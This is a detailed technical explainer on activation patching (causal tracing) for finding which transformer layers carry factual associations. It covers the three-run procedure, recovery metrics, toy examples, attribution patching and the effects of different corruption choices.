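# Activation patching for finding the transformer layer that carries a factual association

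## What the test asks of a transformer

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network affect its output. The experimenter runs the network on one input and saves the numbers it computes, then runs it on a second input and replaces some of its numbers with the corresponding saved ones. If the output moves towards the first run's output, the replaced part contributes to the difference between the two. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, and one of its best-known uses is studying how language models recall facts. A model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" has to get the city from its own parameters, because the prompt does not mention it. Experimenters can look for where this happens by patching the model one layer at a time.

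### From prompt to prediction

The models are autoregressive transformers, which take a sequence of tokens and output a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one, so a model may receive "Needle" as "Need" followed by "le". This report often refers to the last subject token, here "le", where the subject's name is complete, and the last prompt token, here "of", where the model predicts the answer.

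The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model on which researchers first ran the layer-by-layer test for facts. After each layer there is one vector at each position, the residual-stream state. A layer does not replace this vector. It adds to it, and Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, give this formula for the step:

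$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the state at position $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^{(l)}$ is the output of attention, which mixes in information from position $i$ and the positions before it. The term $m_i^{(l)}$ is the output of the feed-forward block (often "MLP", for multilayer perceptron), which works on position $i$ alone: it multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In GPT-2 the feed-forward block receives the old state with the attention output already added, while some other models, such as GPT-J, run the two in parallel. After the last layer the model converts the state at "of" into next-token probabilities. The weights are the numbers that training fixed, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt. The states and the two outputs are activations, which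 the model computes afresh each time.

A feed-forward block takes input only from its own position, so attention must carry anything the words "Space Needle" contribute to the prediction at "of". Attention takes input only from the current and earlier positions, so the states at "le" are identical whether the prompt continues "is in the city of" or "opened in the year". Those states therefore cannot contain an answer specific to one of these questions, but they can contain things the model associates with the Space Needle, perhaps including the city, which attention can then carry to a later position.

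Applying the formula repeatedly, back to the embedding, gives the form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use in their survey of the field:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(a_i^{(k)} + m_i^{(k)}\right)$$

The state after layer $l$ is the embedding plus everything the layers up to $l$ have added at that position. After fifteen layers it is a sum of thirty-one vectors: the embedding, fifteen attention outputs and fifteen feed-forward outputs. This sum leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that, as Barez and colleagues note, mostly just reweights the contributions for a fixed input. Overwriting the state after layer 15 replaces all thirty-one vectors at once, so the result alone does not show which of them mattered.

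### Fact triples and CounterFact

Researchers need a uniform format to run the test on many facts. Meng and colleagues write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, city, Seattle). The prompt expresses the subject and the relation, and the experiment measures the probability of the object. Triples have a direction, and when Meng and colleagues altered facts inside a model, they had to edit "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately.

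The CounterFact dataset has 21,919 records, with 20,391 different subjects and 749 objects. It is based on ParaRel, an earlier collection of facts with hand-written prompt templates, whose subjects and objects all have entries in the Wikidata knowledge base. Each template expresses one relation and works with any suitable subject. For example, "{} plays the sport of" can be filled in with LeBron James or any other athlete. Each record includes the true object, a false one, two rewordings of the prompt, and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects that have the same true object. The Louvre and the Eiffel Tower are neighbours in this sense because both are in Paris.

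The dataset includes false objects because Meng and colleagues designed it to test edits to a model's facts. For tracing they needed only the true objects, and only facts that the model already gets right, since a model that never produces "Seattle" has no correct answer for the test to disrupt and restore. They let GPT-2 XL continue the prompts, kept the cases in which it named the correct object before any other capitalised word, and drew 1,000 of these at random. Average results from this sample describe facts that the model can recall, not how it behaves when it guesses.

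### Reading a state and changing it

An older way to look for information inside a network is to train a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes collecting a trained network's internal vectors for many inputs and training a separate classifier to predict some property from them. For the Space Needle, one could collect the states at the last subject token for thousands of landmarks, train a classifier to name the city, and test it on landmarks it has not seen.

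If the probe succeeds on the states after layer 30, the city can be recovered from those states, but later parts of the model may not recover it. For example, attention might have copied the city to "of" at layer 25 and not used the original again. The probe's score would be the same either way, because it does not depend on the model's own predictions.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes could still recover tense from the networks. In one recurrent network, their accuracy was 82.8%, where guessing gives 50%, compared with 82.9% when the same network was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Much of this information seems to have come from the pretrained word embeddings that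 the networks started with. These were small recurrent and bag-of-words models, but a probe can recover information that a model doesn't use, whatever the architecture.

Probes sometimes find information that a model uses, but in two studies Belinkov reviews, the researchers had to change the model's states to find out. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's states and saw its handling of subject–verb agreement improve. Elazar and colleagues removed properties that probes had found and concluded that removing a property need not hurt performance much, even when a probe detects it accurately.

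Activation patching is a change of this kind. The experimenter overwrites one state and lets the rest of the network run from there. The weights, the prompt and everything computed earlier stay the same, so if the probability of "Seattle" rises, the replacement caused the rise. This conclusion covers only one replacement in one pair of runs, but it concerns what the model does with the state, which a probe's accuracy doesn't measure.

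### Where the method comes from

The reasoning behind the test predates transformers and comes from the statistics of cause and effect. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first presented in 2001, Pearl (2013) considers a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. To isolate the part of the drug's effect that runs through the aspirin, Pearl proposes withholding the drug but giving each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it. He calls the resulting change the natural indirect effect. The aspirin is the mediator, the intermediate step between the drug and the disease. The natural indirect effect is hard to measure in a clinic, because the only way to learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken on the drug is to give that patient the drug.

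A neural network avoids this problem because we can rerun it on the same sentence under any intervention. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) used this to study gender bias in GPT-2 and several other models. In one example, given "The nurse said that", the model assigned 22.4% to "she" and 3.1% to "he", a ratio of "he" to "she" of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To measure how much of that change passes through a particular neuron, Vig and colleagues left "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". The neuron is the mediator here, as the aspirin was in the earlier example. They did the same with attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention, and found that in GPT-2 small, intervening on ten heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144.

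Meng and colleagues applied the design to facts, with the residual-stream state at one position and one layer as the main mediator. They damage the embeddings of the subject's name so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle", restore one state from the undamaged run, and measure how much of the lost probability returns. The damaged prompt corresponds to the patient without the drug, and the restored state corresponds to the aspirin.

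Activation patching is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention, causal mediation analysis and representation denoising (Zhang and Nanda, 2023, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*), but usage varies. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, also counts overwriting a state with zeros or an average as activation patching. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, which would exclude such replacements. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise against the term "causal tracing" because some authors use it only for the version with random noise on the subject, while others use it for any test that puts clean states into a corrupted run.

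### Carrying, computing and storing

"Where does a large language model store its facts?" is the opening sentence of the paper by Meng and colleagues. Put less formally, as "where is the fact?", it runs together three questions that can have different answers:

- Which states carry the information, in the sense that later parts of the model use them to produce "Seattle"?
- Which block computes it, turning a representation of the name into one from which the city is available?
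- Which weights store it, so that the model would answer differently if they were different?

An invented case shows how the answers can differ. Suppose that the feed-forward block of layer 12 writes the city into the state at "le", and that attention in layer 30 moves it to "of". Every state at "le" from layer 12 to layer 29 then carries the city. Restoring the state after layer 20 brings back "Seattle", although layer 20 did not help produce it. Restoring the state after layer 8 may well do so too. That state does not contain the city yet, but it identifies the Space Needle, so layer 12 can still write the city. The restored states would score well over a wide range of layers, from roughly where the pieces of the name come together at "le" to where attention moves the city to "of", and neither end of that range is at layer 12.

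Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to get "Prize" back, even though the head is also necessary, because the restored value already reflects what the head copied.

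A layer can help compute an answer in more than one way, and showing that the model needs the layer does not show which way it helps. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), who studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, complain that the term "retrieval" has no clear definition. On their account, a layer can be necessary because it extracts all or part of the answer from the model's parameters, because it prepares the subject's representation so that the answer is easier to extract, or because it puts an extracted answer into a form that the model can decode.

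The layer a trace identifies also depends on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing located "Paris" at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The first and third prompts are identical through the word "Tower", so the undamaged model computes the same states at every layer for that part of the prompt. The shift from layer 16 to layer 20 must therefore come from later positions, unless it is due to chance variation in the damage. The model's weights were also the same for all three prompts, so it is hard to interpret the traced layer as the place where the fact is stored.

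Patching is furthest from answering where a fact is stored, because the clean, corrupted and restored runs all use the same weights. A high score supports a claim about storage only if the block whose output matters supplied the city from its own weight matrices, rather than reworking something that earlier blocks had supplied. Meng and colleagues hypothesized that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers hold the facts. To test this, they rewrote the weights of one such block and checked whether the model's answers changed to match.

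## Running the layer-by-layer test

The test runs the same prompt in three ways: with the subject intact, with the subject corrupted, and with the subject corrupted but one hidden state restored from the intact run. Repeating the third run for every layer and position is most of the work.

### The three runs

For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose a fact that the model knows.
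2. Do the clean run. Save the residual-stream state at every position after every layer, and record the score for "Seattle".
3. Do the corrupted run. Damage the embeddings of "Space", "Need" and "le", let the model compute everything from them, and record the new score.
4. Do a restored run. Start from the same damaged embeddings, but overwrite the state at one position after one layer with its saved clean value. Let the model compute everything after that as usual, and record the score.
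5. Repeat step 4 for every other layer and position.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for other facts, and average.

The damage can be random noise or a different subject of the same length, and the score can be the probability of "Seattle" or a measure based on the model's raw outputs. If $s$ is the score, $i$ the restored position and $l$ the restored layer, the three runs give

$$\mathrm{TE} = s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}$$

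$$\mathrm{IE}(i,l) = s_{\text{restored}}(i,l) - s_{\text{corrupted}}$$

$$\mathrm{recovery}(i,l) = \frac{\mathrm{IE}(i,l)}{\mathrm{TE}}$$

The total effect (TE) is how much the corruption lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the indirect effect (IE) is how much restoring one clean state raises it again. If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.35 in the restored run, the total effect is 0.50, the indirect effect is 0.25 and the recovery (IE/TE) is 0.5. Recovery usually falls between 0 and 1, but it can fall outside that range. It is negative when restoring the clean state makes the answer less likely than it was in the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues found negative average effects in GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, for states before the last subject token.

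"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" reports a main experiment on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knows. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, and the paper gives the average total effect as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the last subject token after layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 points on average, about 0.47 of the total effect. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 15 is the sixteenth layer.

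Recovery is divided by the total effect, so facts with a small total effect can distort the average. Suppose one fact has clean, corrupted and restored scores of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.30, and another has 0.12, 0.10 and 0.16. Their recoveries are 0.5 and 3, with a mean of 1.75, even though corruption barely lowered the second fact's score. Dividing the average indirect effect by the average total effect gives a more sensible 0.62. Prompts also differ in length, so positions have to be matched by their role in the sentence, such as "last subject token", before averaging. The same role can matter for one fact and not for another. For "Windows Media Player", Meng and colleagues found that the decisive token was "Windows", while the end of the name contributed little.

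In pseudocode, with noise as the damage:

```
for each fact:
    clean_states, clean_score = run(prompt)
    for each noise sample:
        corrupted_score = run(prompt, noise)
        add (clean_score - corrupted_score) to TE
        for each layer l:
            for each position i:
                restored_score = run(prompt, noise,
                    overwrite state[l, i] with clean_states[l, i])
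                add (restored_score - corrupted_score) to IE[l, role of i]

recovery[l, role] = mean(IE[l, role]) / mean(TE)
```

The corrupted run and the restored runs inside the loop use the same noise. If each run used fresh noise, some of the difference between their scores would be due to chance. Meng and colleagues used ten noise samples for each fact.

The *transformer_lens.patching* module in TransformerLens, an open-source interpretability library, has functions that run these loops. They take the corrupted prompt as tokens, the saved clean activations and a scoring function, and return one score for each patch. Token input works well when the prompt is corrupted by replacing the subject, but adding noise to the embeddings requires extra code.

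### What stays corrupted

Suppose the experimenter restores the clean state at "le" after layer 15. Up to that point the restored run is identical to the corrupted run, so fifteen layers have processed a damaged name at every position from "Space" onwards. The clean state replaces the result of that processing only at "le".

The states at "Space" and "Need" stay corrupted through all the remaining layers, because attention never moves information backwards. The later states at "le" itself are a mixture. In layer 16, the model computes

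$$\tilde h_{\text{le}}^{(16)} = h_{\text{le}}^{(15)} + \tilde a_{\text{le}}^{(16)} + \tilde m_{\text{le}}^{(16)}$$

where the first term on the right is the clean state. The tildes mark values that the model computes afresh in the restored run. The attention output $\tilde a$ draws on the clean state at "le" but also on the corrupted states at "Space" and "Need", and the feed-forward output $\tilde m$ depends on that mixture. So the state after layer 16 is close to its clean value only if little of what attention adds there depends on the earlier tokens.

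At "is", "in", "the", "city" and "of", the states remain corrupted up to layer 15. From layer 16 onwards, attention can bring in clean information from "le", and the state at "of" may end up nearly clean although the experimenter never changed it directly. The test depends on this, because if the experimenter also held the later states at their corrupted values, the restored state could never affect the prediction. But the state at "of" also keeps whatever it took in from the damaged name during the first fifteen layers, which can hold recovery below 1 even when the restored state contains all the information needed for the answer.

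The states at "The", which comes before the subject, are the same in all three runs, so restoring them changes nothing and an experimenter can skip them.

### Restorations that always succeed

Restoring the output of layer $l$ at every position gives full recovery in any model and for any fact, because the remaining layers receive exactly what they received in the clean run and so compute the same answer. This is true for every layer, so the result can't distinguish one layer from another. To get an informative result, the experimenter must leave some positions corrupted.

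The model computes its prediction only from the last prompt token's state after the last layer, so restoring that state always brings back the clean score, as Meng and colleagues note. They also found strong effects at the same token in the layers just before the last, and called these unsurprising. By those layers, the answer must already be at that position or on its way there, whichever layer first produced it.

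If the subject is a single token and the damage affects only its embedding, restoring that embedding undoes all the damage, and recovery starts at exactly 1. The curve for such a fact cannot show where the model puts the name together. Many one-token subjects will also raise a sample's average recovery in the earliest layers, so it makes sense to plot them separately.

The guaranteed results are still useful for testing the code. If restoring the last prompt token after the last layer gives a recovery other than 1, the code has a bug. Another check is to overwrite a state with its own value from the same run, which should not change the output. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) patched a layer with its own activations, and the output changed by 0.0.

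Such checks can catch a program that saves one quantity and overwrites another. Jiang points out in *Refit the Probe* (2026) that, in models with the GPT-NeoX architecture, a standard option for returning the hidden states gives the state after each layer except the last. The final entry it returns has already been through the model's final layer normalisation. If the program writes that vector back as the state after the last layer, the model normalises it a second time, and the score will usually differ from the clean one.

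### A two-token example

The following model is invented. It has five layers, and the subject has two tokens, "Space" and "Needle", both corrupted. The layers do this:

- In layer 1, attention brings the first half of the name to the second token.
- In layers 2 and 3, the feed-forward block adds 1 to an attribute total at the second token, provided that the whole name is present there.
- In layer 4, attention copies the total from the second token's state after layer 3 to the last prompt token.
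- Layer 5 adds nothing.

The score is the total that reaches the last prompt token. It is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 2. Layer 0 in the table stands for the embeddings, before any layer has run.

| State restored after layer | Clean state at the second token | Recovery, second token | Recovery, last prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | half the name | 0 | 0 |
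| 1 | whole name, total 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | whole name, total 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | whole name, total 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | whole name, total 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | whole name, total 2 | 0 | 1 |

Restoring only the second token's embedding gives no recovery, because layer 1 still fetches the first half of the name from a corrupted token. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this kind of arrangement to an AND gate, because the result needs both inputs and restoring one isn't enough. Restoring both embeddings would give full recovery.

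The state restored after layer 1 contains the whole name, so layers 2 and 3 add their contributions as usual, layer 4 copies a total of 2, and recovery is 1. The state restored after layer 2 already includes the first contribution, and the state restored after layer 3 includes both. The state restored after layer 4 also contains the right total, but restoring it there is too late because layer 4 has already copied a total of 0 to the last prompt token and no later layer reads from the subject.

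The pattern is reversed at the last prompt token. Restoring that token's clean state after any of layers 0 to 3 has no effect, because layer 4 then copies in the corrupted total. Restoring it after layer 4 gives a recovery of 1, because the clean state by then contains the total.

The second token's curve therefore rises where the model has assembled the name, stays flat, and then falls once attention has extracted the needed information. Layer 1 gets the same score as layer 3, even though the model has not yet retrieved anything about the Space Needle by the end of layer 1. The curve would also be the same if the block in layer 2 supplied the whole total and the block in layer 3 did nothing.

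The same two curves could also come from a model that looks the fact up in layer 5 at the last prompt token, rather than in layer 2 or 3 at the second token. Suppose the blocks in layers 2 and 3 do nothing, layer 4 copies the name to the last prompt token, and the feed-forward block of layer 5 looks up the attribute there. Restoring the second token would still give 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and restoring the last prompt token would still give 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1.

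Khan and his co-authors found the same crossing of two curves in Laya, a real 421-million-parameter model that chooses between answer options, each with a name and a description. They swapped the names between the descriptions and then restored states from the original input. Laya computes each option's score at a marker token, which corresponds to the last prompt token. Restoring the markers too early had no effect, because they took in the swapped names again. Restoring them from layer 16 of 28 onward undid the swap, while restoring the names worked up to about the same layer. When they blocked attention from each marker to its option's name in layers 14 to 17, the share of questions on which the model followed the misplaced name fell from 66.9% to 16.2%. Laya's attention runs in both directions and its task is not factual recall, but two separate methods located the transfer from names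 to markers in the same few layers.

The crossing does not always match the layers that supply the answer so closely. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) studies how Llama 3.1 8B selects between an answer in the prompt and one it learned in training. Patching the residual stream suggested that the learned answer arrives mainly after layer 18 and is complete after layer 24. Finer experiments on the attention outputs showed that layers 13 to 18 were mainly responsible for bringing it in. According to the paper, the patched curve gives only the latest layer at which the intervention still succeeds and cannot identify the attention components that brought the information in.

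Curves averaged over many facts are also smoother than the one in the table, and averaging can create a peak that no single fact has. Suppose recovery is 1 from layer 5 to layer 15 for one fact, from 10 to 20 for another and from 12 to 25 for a third, and 0 elsewhere. Each curve is a plateau, but their average is highest from layer 12 to layer 15. The GPT-2 XL results are at least compatible with this. When Meng and colleagues took the best layer at the last subject token separately for each fact, the average restored probability was 19.5%, a recovery of about 0.59, compared with 0.47 for the best layer overall. Some of the gap may come from picking the highest of 48 noisy scores.

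### The number of forward passes

A forward pass is one run of the model on one prompt. For $N$ facts, $K$ noise samples, $L$ layers and $T$ positions, the full test takes

$$N\,(1 + K + K L T)$$

forward passes: one clean run per fact, one corrupted run per noise sample, and one restored run for each combination of noise sample, layer and position. The Space Needle prompt has nine tokens and GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, which makes 432 states to restore. With ten noise samples, this one fact takes 4,331 passes, and a thousand prompts of the same length take about 4.3 million. Restoring only the last subject token reduces this to 491 passes per fact. Replacing the subject with one other subject, instead of drawing noise ten times, needs 434 passes for all nine positions.

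A restored run is identical to the corrupted run up to the restored layer, so a program can store the corrupted states and start each restored run from that layer. This cuts the computation by about half, averaged over all layers.

These numbers are manageable because there are few states to restore. Testing single neurons requires far more forward passes, one for each activation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

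### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates the effect of every restoration without carrying any of them out. It uses gradients. The gradient of the score with respect to a state tells us, for each number in the vector, how fast the score would change if we changed that number slightly. Multiplying these rates by the actual differences between the clean and corrupted states, and adding up the products, gives

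$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(i,l) = \left(h_i^{(l)} - h_{i*}^{(l)}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial s}{\partial h_i^{(l)}}\Bigg|_{\text{corrupted run}}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the clean state and $h_{i*}^{(l)}$ the corrupted one. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to obtain gradients, covers every position and layer at once. One clean forward pass, one corrupted forward pass and one backward pass are therefore enough for all 432 states. With ten noise samples the estimate takes eleven forward and ten backward passes, where the full test takes 4,331 forward passes. A backward pass costs roughly as much as two forward passes, so the saving is about 140-fold.

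Kramár and colleagues write the formula for the opposite replacement, which puts corrupted values into a clean run, and use the estimates as a first filter. They rank all components by estimated effect and then test the highest-ranked ones with real activation patching. In Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, this found the most important neurons and attention components with less compute than the other methods they tried. One of their prompts required the model to name Spain as the country of Barcelona. Real patching reveals which components the estimate overrated, but components whose effect the estimate wrongly puts near zero are not tested. They therefore concentrated on these errors and found two common causes.

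The first is saturation. The gradient measures the slope only at the corrupted run, and a function can be flat there and steep further on. For instance, an attention weight might follow an S-shaped curve, rising from 0.002 to 0.998 as its input goes from −6 to 6, but extrapolating from the slope at −6 gives a rise of only 0.03. To avoid this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the computation that follows.

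Saturation would also distort the curve in the two-token example. Suppose the feed-forward blocks of layers 2 and 3 respond only when the whole name is present. A slight change to the corrupted state then leaves their output at zero, so the gradient through them is zero. After layer 1, the estimate omits both blocks' contributions. After layer 2, it includes the 1 already in the total but omits what layer 3 would add. The estimated recoveries at the second token are 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 instead of the true 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, so the plateau becomes a peak at layer 3.

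The other cause is cancellation, since a component may raise the score directly and lower it through a later component. If the two effects are +1.0 and −0.9, the true sum is 0.1, but a 10% error in the second effect can shrink the estimate to 0.01. Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so a cancellation through one layer does not hide the component in every estimate. This takes one backward pass per layer.

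Replacing a whole residual-stream state causes a further problem for the gradient estimate, because the change is large and the gradient does not predict how layer normalisation handles large changes. For example, a state of only two numbers might be (1, 0) in the corrupted run and (0, 1) in the clean run. Both states have length 1, so rescaling to length 1 leaves them unchanged, and the correct result of the replacement is (0, 1). The gradient at (1, 0) is zero for changes along the state's own direction, because rescaling cancels them, so the estimate is (1, 1), which still contains the corrupted part. Nanda suggested treating the scaling factor as a constant, which gives the right answer here. In the analysis by Kramár and colleagues, this helps when the two states have similar lengths but very different directions, and often makes the estimate worse when the states are close together.

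Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error arises further downstream, in the network's response to the change. If $\delta$ is the difference between the clean and corrupted values of a component, the error is

$$\mathrm{IE} - \widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the score, which describe how the gradient itself changes. They compared this curvature with that of the patched neuron's own activation function. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. By their account, the fixes of Kramár and colleagues are incomplete because they deal only with what happens close to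 the patched component.

One additional backward pass gives the quadratic term without computing all of $H$. Zhang and Wang add this term to the estimate as a correction. They also divide its size by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 0 suggests that the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means that the correction could be as large as the estimate. They screen all components with ordinary attribution patching and correct only those with high scores. For large changes, they divide the path from the corrupted to the clean value into steps and correct each one. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B.

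The reliability score depends on curvature at the corrupted value, so it can miss a function that is completely flat there and changes further along. In the two-token example, the estimate after layer 2 is half the true effect, but the score would be 0 because the second derivatives are zero. Taking several steps helps if one of them lands where the function is changing.

Kramár and colleagues suggest that ordinary activation patching may be the better choice for whole layers, and they see no benefit from their faster, gradient-based method when prompts are short. On a task in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, their improved estimates were notably worse when they put clean values into a corrupted run, as the layer-by-layer test does. They had no satisfactory explanation for this. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse units such as residual-stream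 states and then moving to smaller ones. The gradient estimates are most useful at that later stage, when the candidates are attention heads or neurons.

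## Choosing how to corrupt the prompt and score the answer

In the three-run procedure, the experimenter chooses how to corrupt the subject and what to use as the score $s$, and both choices affect the result. In GPT-2 XL, changing the corruption made a clear peak almost disappear, and changing the score moved much of the measured effect from the last subject token to the tokens before it.

### How much noise to add

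Meng and colleagues corrupt the prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the embedding of every subject token. The noise is a vector of random numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. The text stays the same, so this method works for any subject and needs no second prompt.

The noise has to be strong. When Meng and colleagues used noise of one standard deviation instead of three, the average total effect became very small, which left too little of a gap to see what a restored state contributes. Uniform noise between −3 and +3 standard deviations gave smaller but usable effects, as did noise with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings. The uniform noise is weaker than the three-standard-deviation noise because its standard deviation is only $\sqrt{3}\approx1.7$ times that of the embeddings.

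A rough calculation shows why the factor matters. Suppose an embedding consists of many independent numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the noise has standard deviation $k\sigma$. The noise is then almost perpendicular to the embedding, and the cosine similarity between the clean and the noisy vector is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}$$

which is 0.71 for $k=1$ and 0.32 for $k=3$. At 0.71 the noisy vector for "Space" is probably still much closer to "Space" than to any other token, so the model can often work out the name. At $k=3$ the vector points mostly in a random direction and is about 3.2 times as long as a normal embedding. No text contains such a token, so the model never met anything like it in training.

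In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) varied the noise in an experiment on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each feed-forward block in this model has 128 smaller networks, called experts, and only eight of them process a given token. The researchers restored the contribution of one expert in layer 44 at the last prompt token, for 128 facts, and scored the results by logit difference. The ratio in the fourth column is calculated from the two averages before it.

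| Noise (standard deviations) | Average total effect | Average indirect effect | Ratio | Facts with a positive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 43% |
| 2 | 4.91 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 55% |
| 3 | 5.70 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 66% |
| 4 | 6.00 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 67% |

The expert restores about 8% of the total effect at every noise level. Weak noise mainly makes the effect harder to detect in individual facts, and raising the noise from three standard deviations to four changes little. But Lu and colleagues chose the layer and the expert beforehand, so the experiment does not show whether a different layer would have ranked first under weaker noise.

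Even strong noise leaves some facts with a small total effect. Lu and colleagues dropped every fact whose clean logit difference was below 1.0 or fell by less than 0.5 under noise. These filters and the requirement that both answers be single tokens left 66% of the records they checked for Qwen3 and 44% for Mixtral 8x7B, so the two models were tested on different facts. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models evaluate sources, also uses noise of three standard deviations and ten draws. It keeps all the cases but clips extreme recoveries at the 5th and 95th percentiles, because some recoveries have denominators close to zero.

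"Three standard deviations" can also mean different amounts of noise, depending on which embeddings are measured. Meng and colleagues measured the spread of embeddings over a body of text, so common tokens count more often. Lu and colleagues used the whole embedding matrix, so every token in the vocabulary counts once. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses only the tokens of the subjects. It helps if a paper gives the resulting noise level as well as the number of standard deviations.

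Three standard deviations of noise may not be enough. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, studied models that judge whether the combination of an image and a request is safe. They added noise of this strength to all the image's embeddings in 66 cases where a model had correctly judged an image unsafe, and the verdict changed in only 28. The logit difference typically changed by 2.7, 2.8 and 5.6 in the three models, compared with 8.6, 7.1 and 17.4 when they swapped in a safe version of the image that differed in one small region. One possible reason is that an image takes up hundreds of tokens, so a model can average out much of the noise.

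### Replacing the subject

The main alternative is to run the model on a second prompt with a different subject, such as "The Colosseum is in" instead of "The Eiffel Tower is in". The correct answer for the corrupted run is then "Rome", and researchers test which states from the clean run restore "Paris".

The two subjects need the same number of tokens, because each saved state must be restored to a corresponding position. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models cope with damaged inputs, excludes all corruptions that change the token count from its patching experiments. Hochman and colleagues also match the type of subject. In the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they replace Angela Merkel with Bill Gates, which changes the answer from "German" to "English". Such pairs take some effort to find, and an unusual name may have no good match.

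Replacing the subject gives the model ordinary text, but the test then finds only what distinguishes the two subjects. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, for example, are both landmarks in European capitals. If a layer adds "landmark" or "in Europe" to the subject's representation, it does so in both runs, so restoring its clean output changes little. Noise can remove these shared properties too, so a trace with noise may include layers that supply general information about the subject as well as those that supply the city.

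Replacement also introduces a competing answer. The restored state has to make "Paris" more likely while the rest of the network is still processing a prompt about the Colosseum. Noise usually introduces no such coherent alternative, so the two methods measure somewhat different things even if the noise doesn't disrupt the model's internal workings.

### The 2023 comparison on GPT-2

Zhang and Nanda compared the two corruptions in 2023, in what they believed to be the first systematic study of such choices. They collected 145 pairs of prompts from Meng and colleagues' data. The prompts in each pair had the same length but different answers. In one pair, the answers are the cities of the Eiffel Tower and the Kinkakuji Temple, and in another, they are the developers of the Wii MotionPlus and the Chromebook Pixel. Each prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. GPT-2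 XL gave the right answers an average probability of 49.0%.

Zhang and Nanda restored the outputs of five adjacent feed-forward blocks at a time, at the last subject token. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. With replacement, the peak was barely visible, whether they scored by probability or by logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high under noise as under replacement. Both curves were also high in the first three layers, which they set aside because the first feed-forward block in GPT-2 strongly affects the output on any task.

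This experiment concerns feed-forward outputs, each of which is only one term in a residual-stream state, so its result may not hold for restored states. But it matters that the prominence of the middle feed-forward blocks depends so much on the corruption, because Meng and colleagues place the facts in those blocks.

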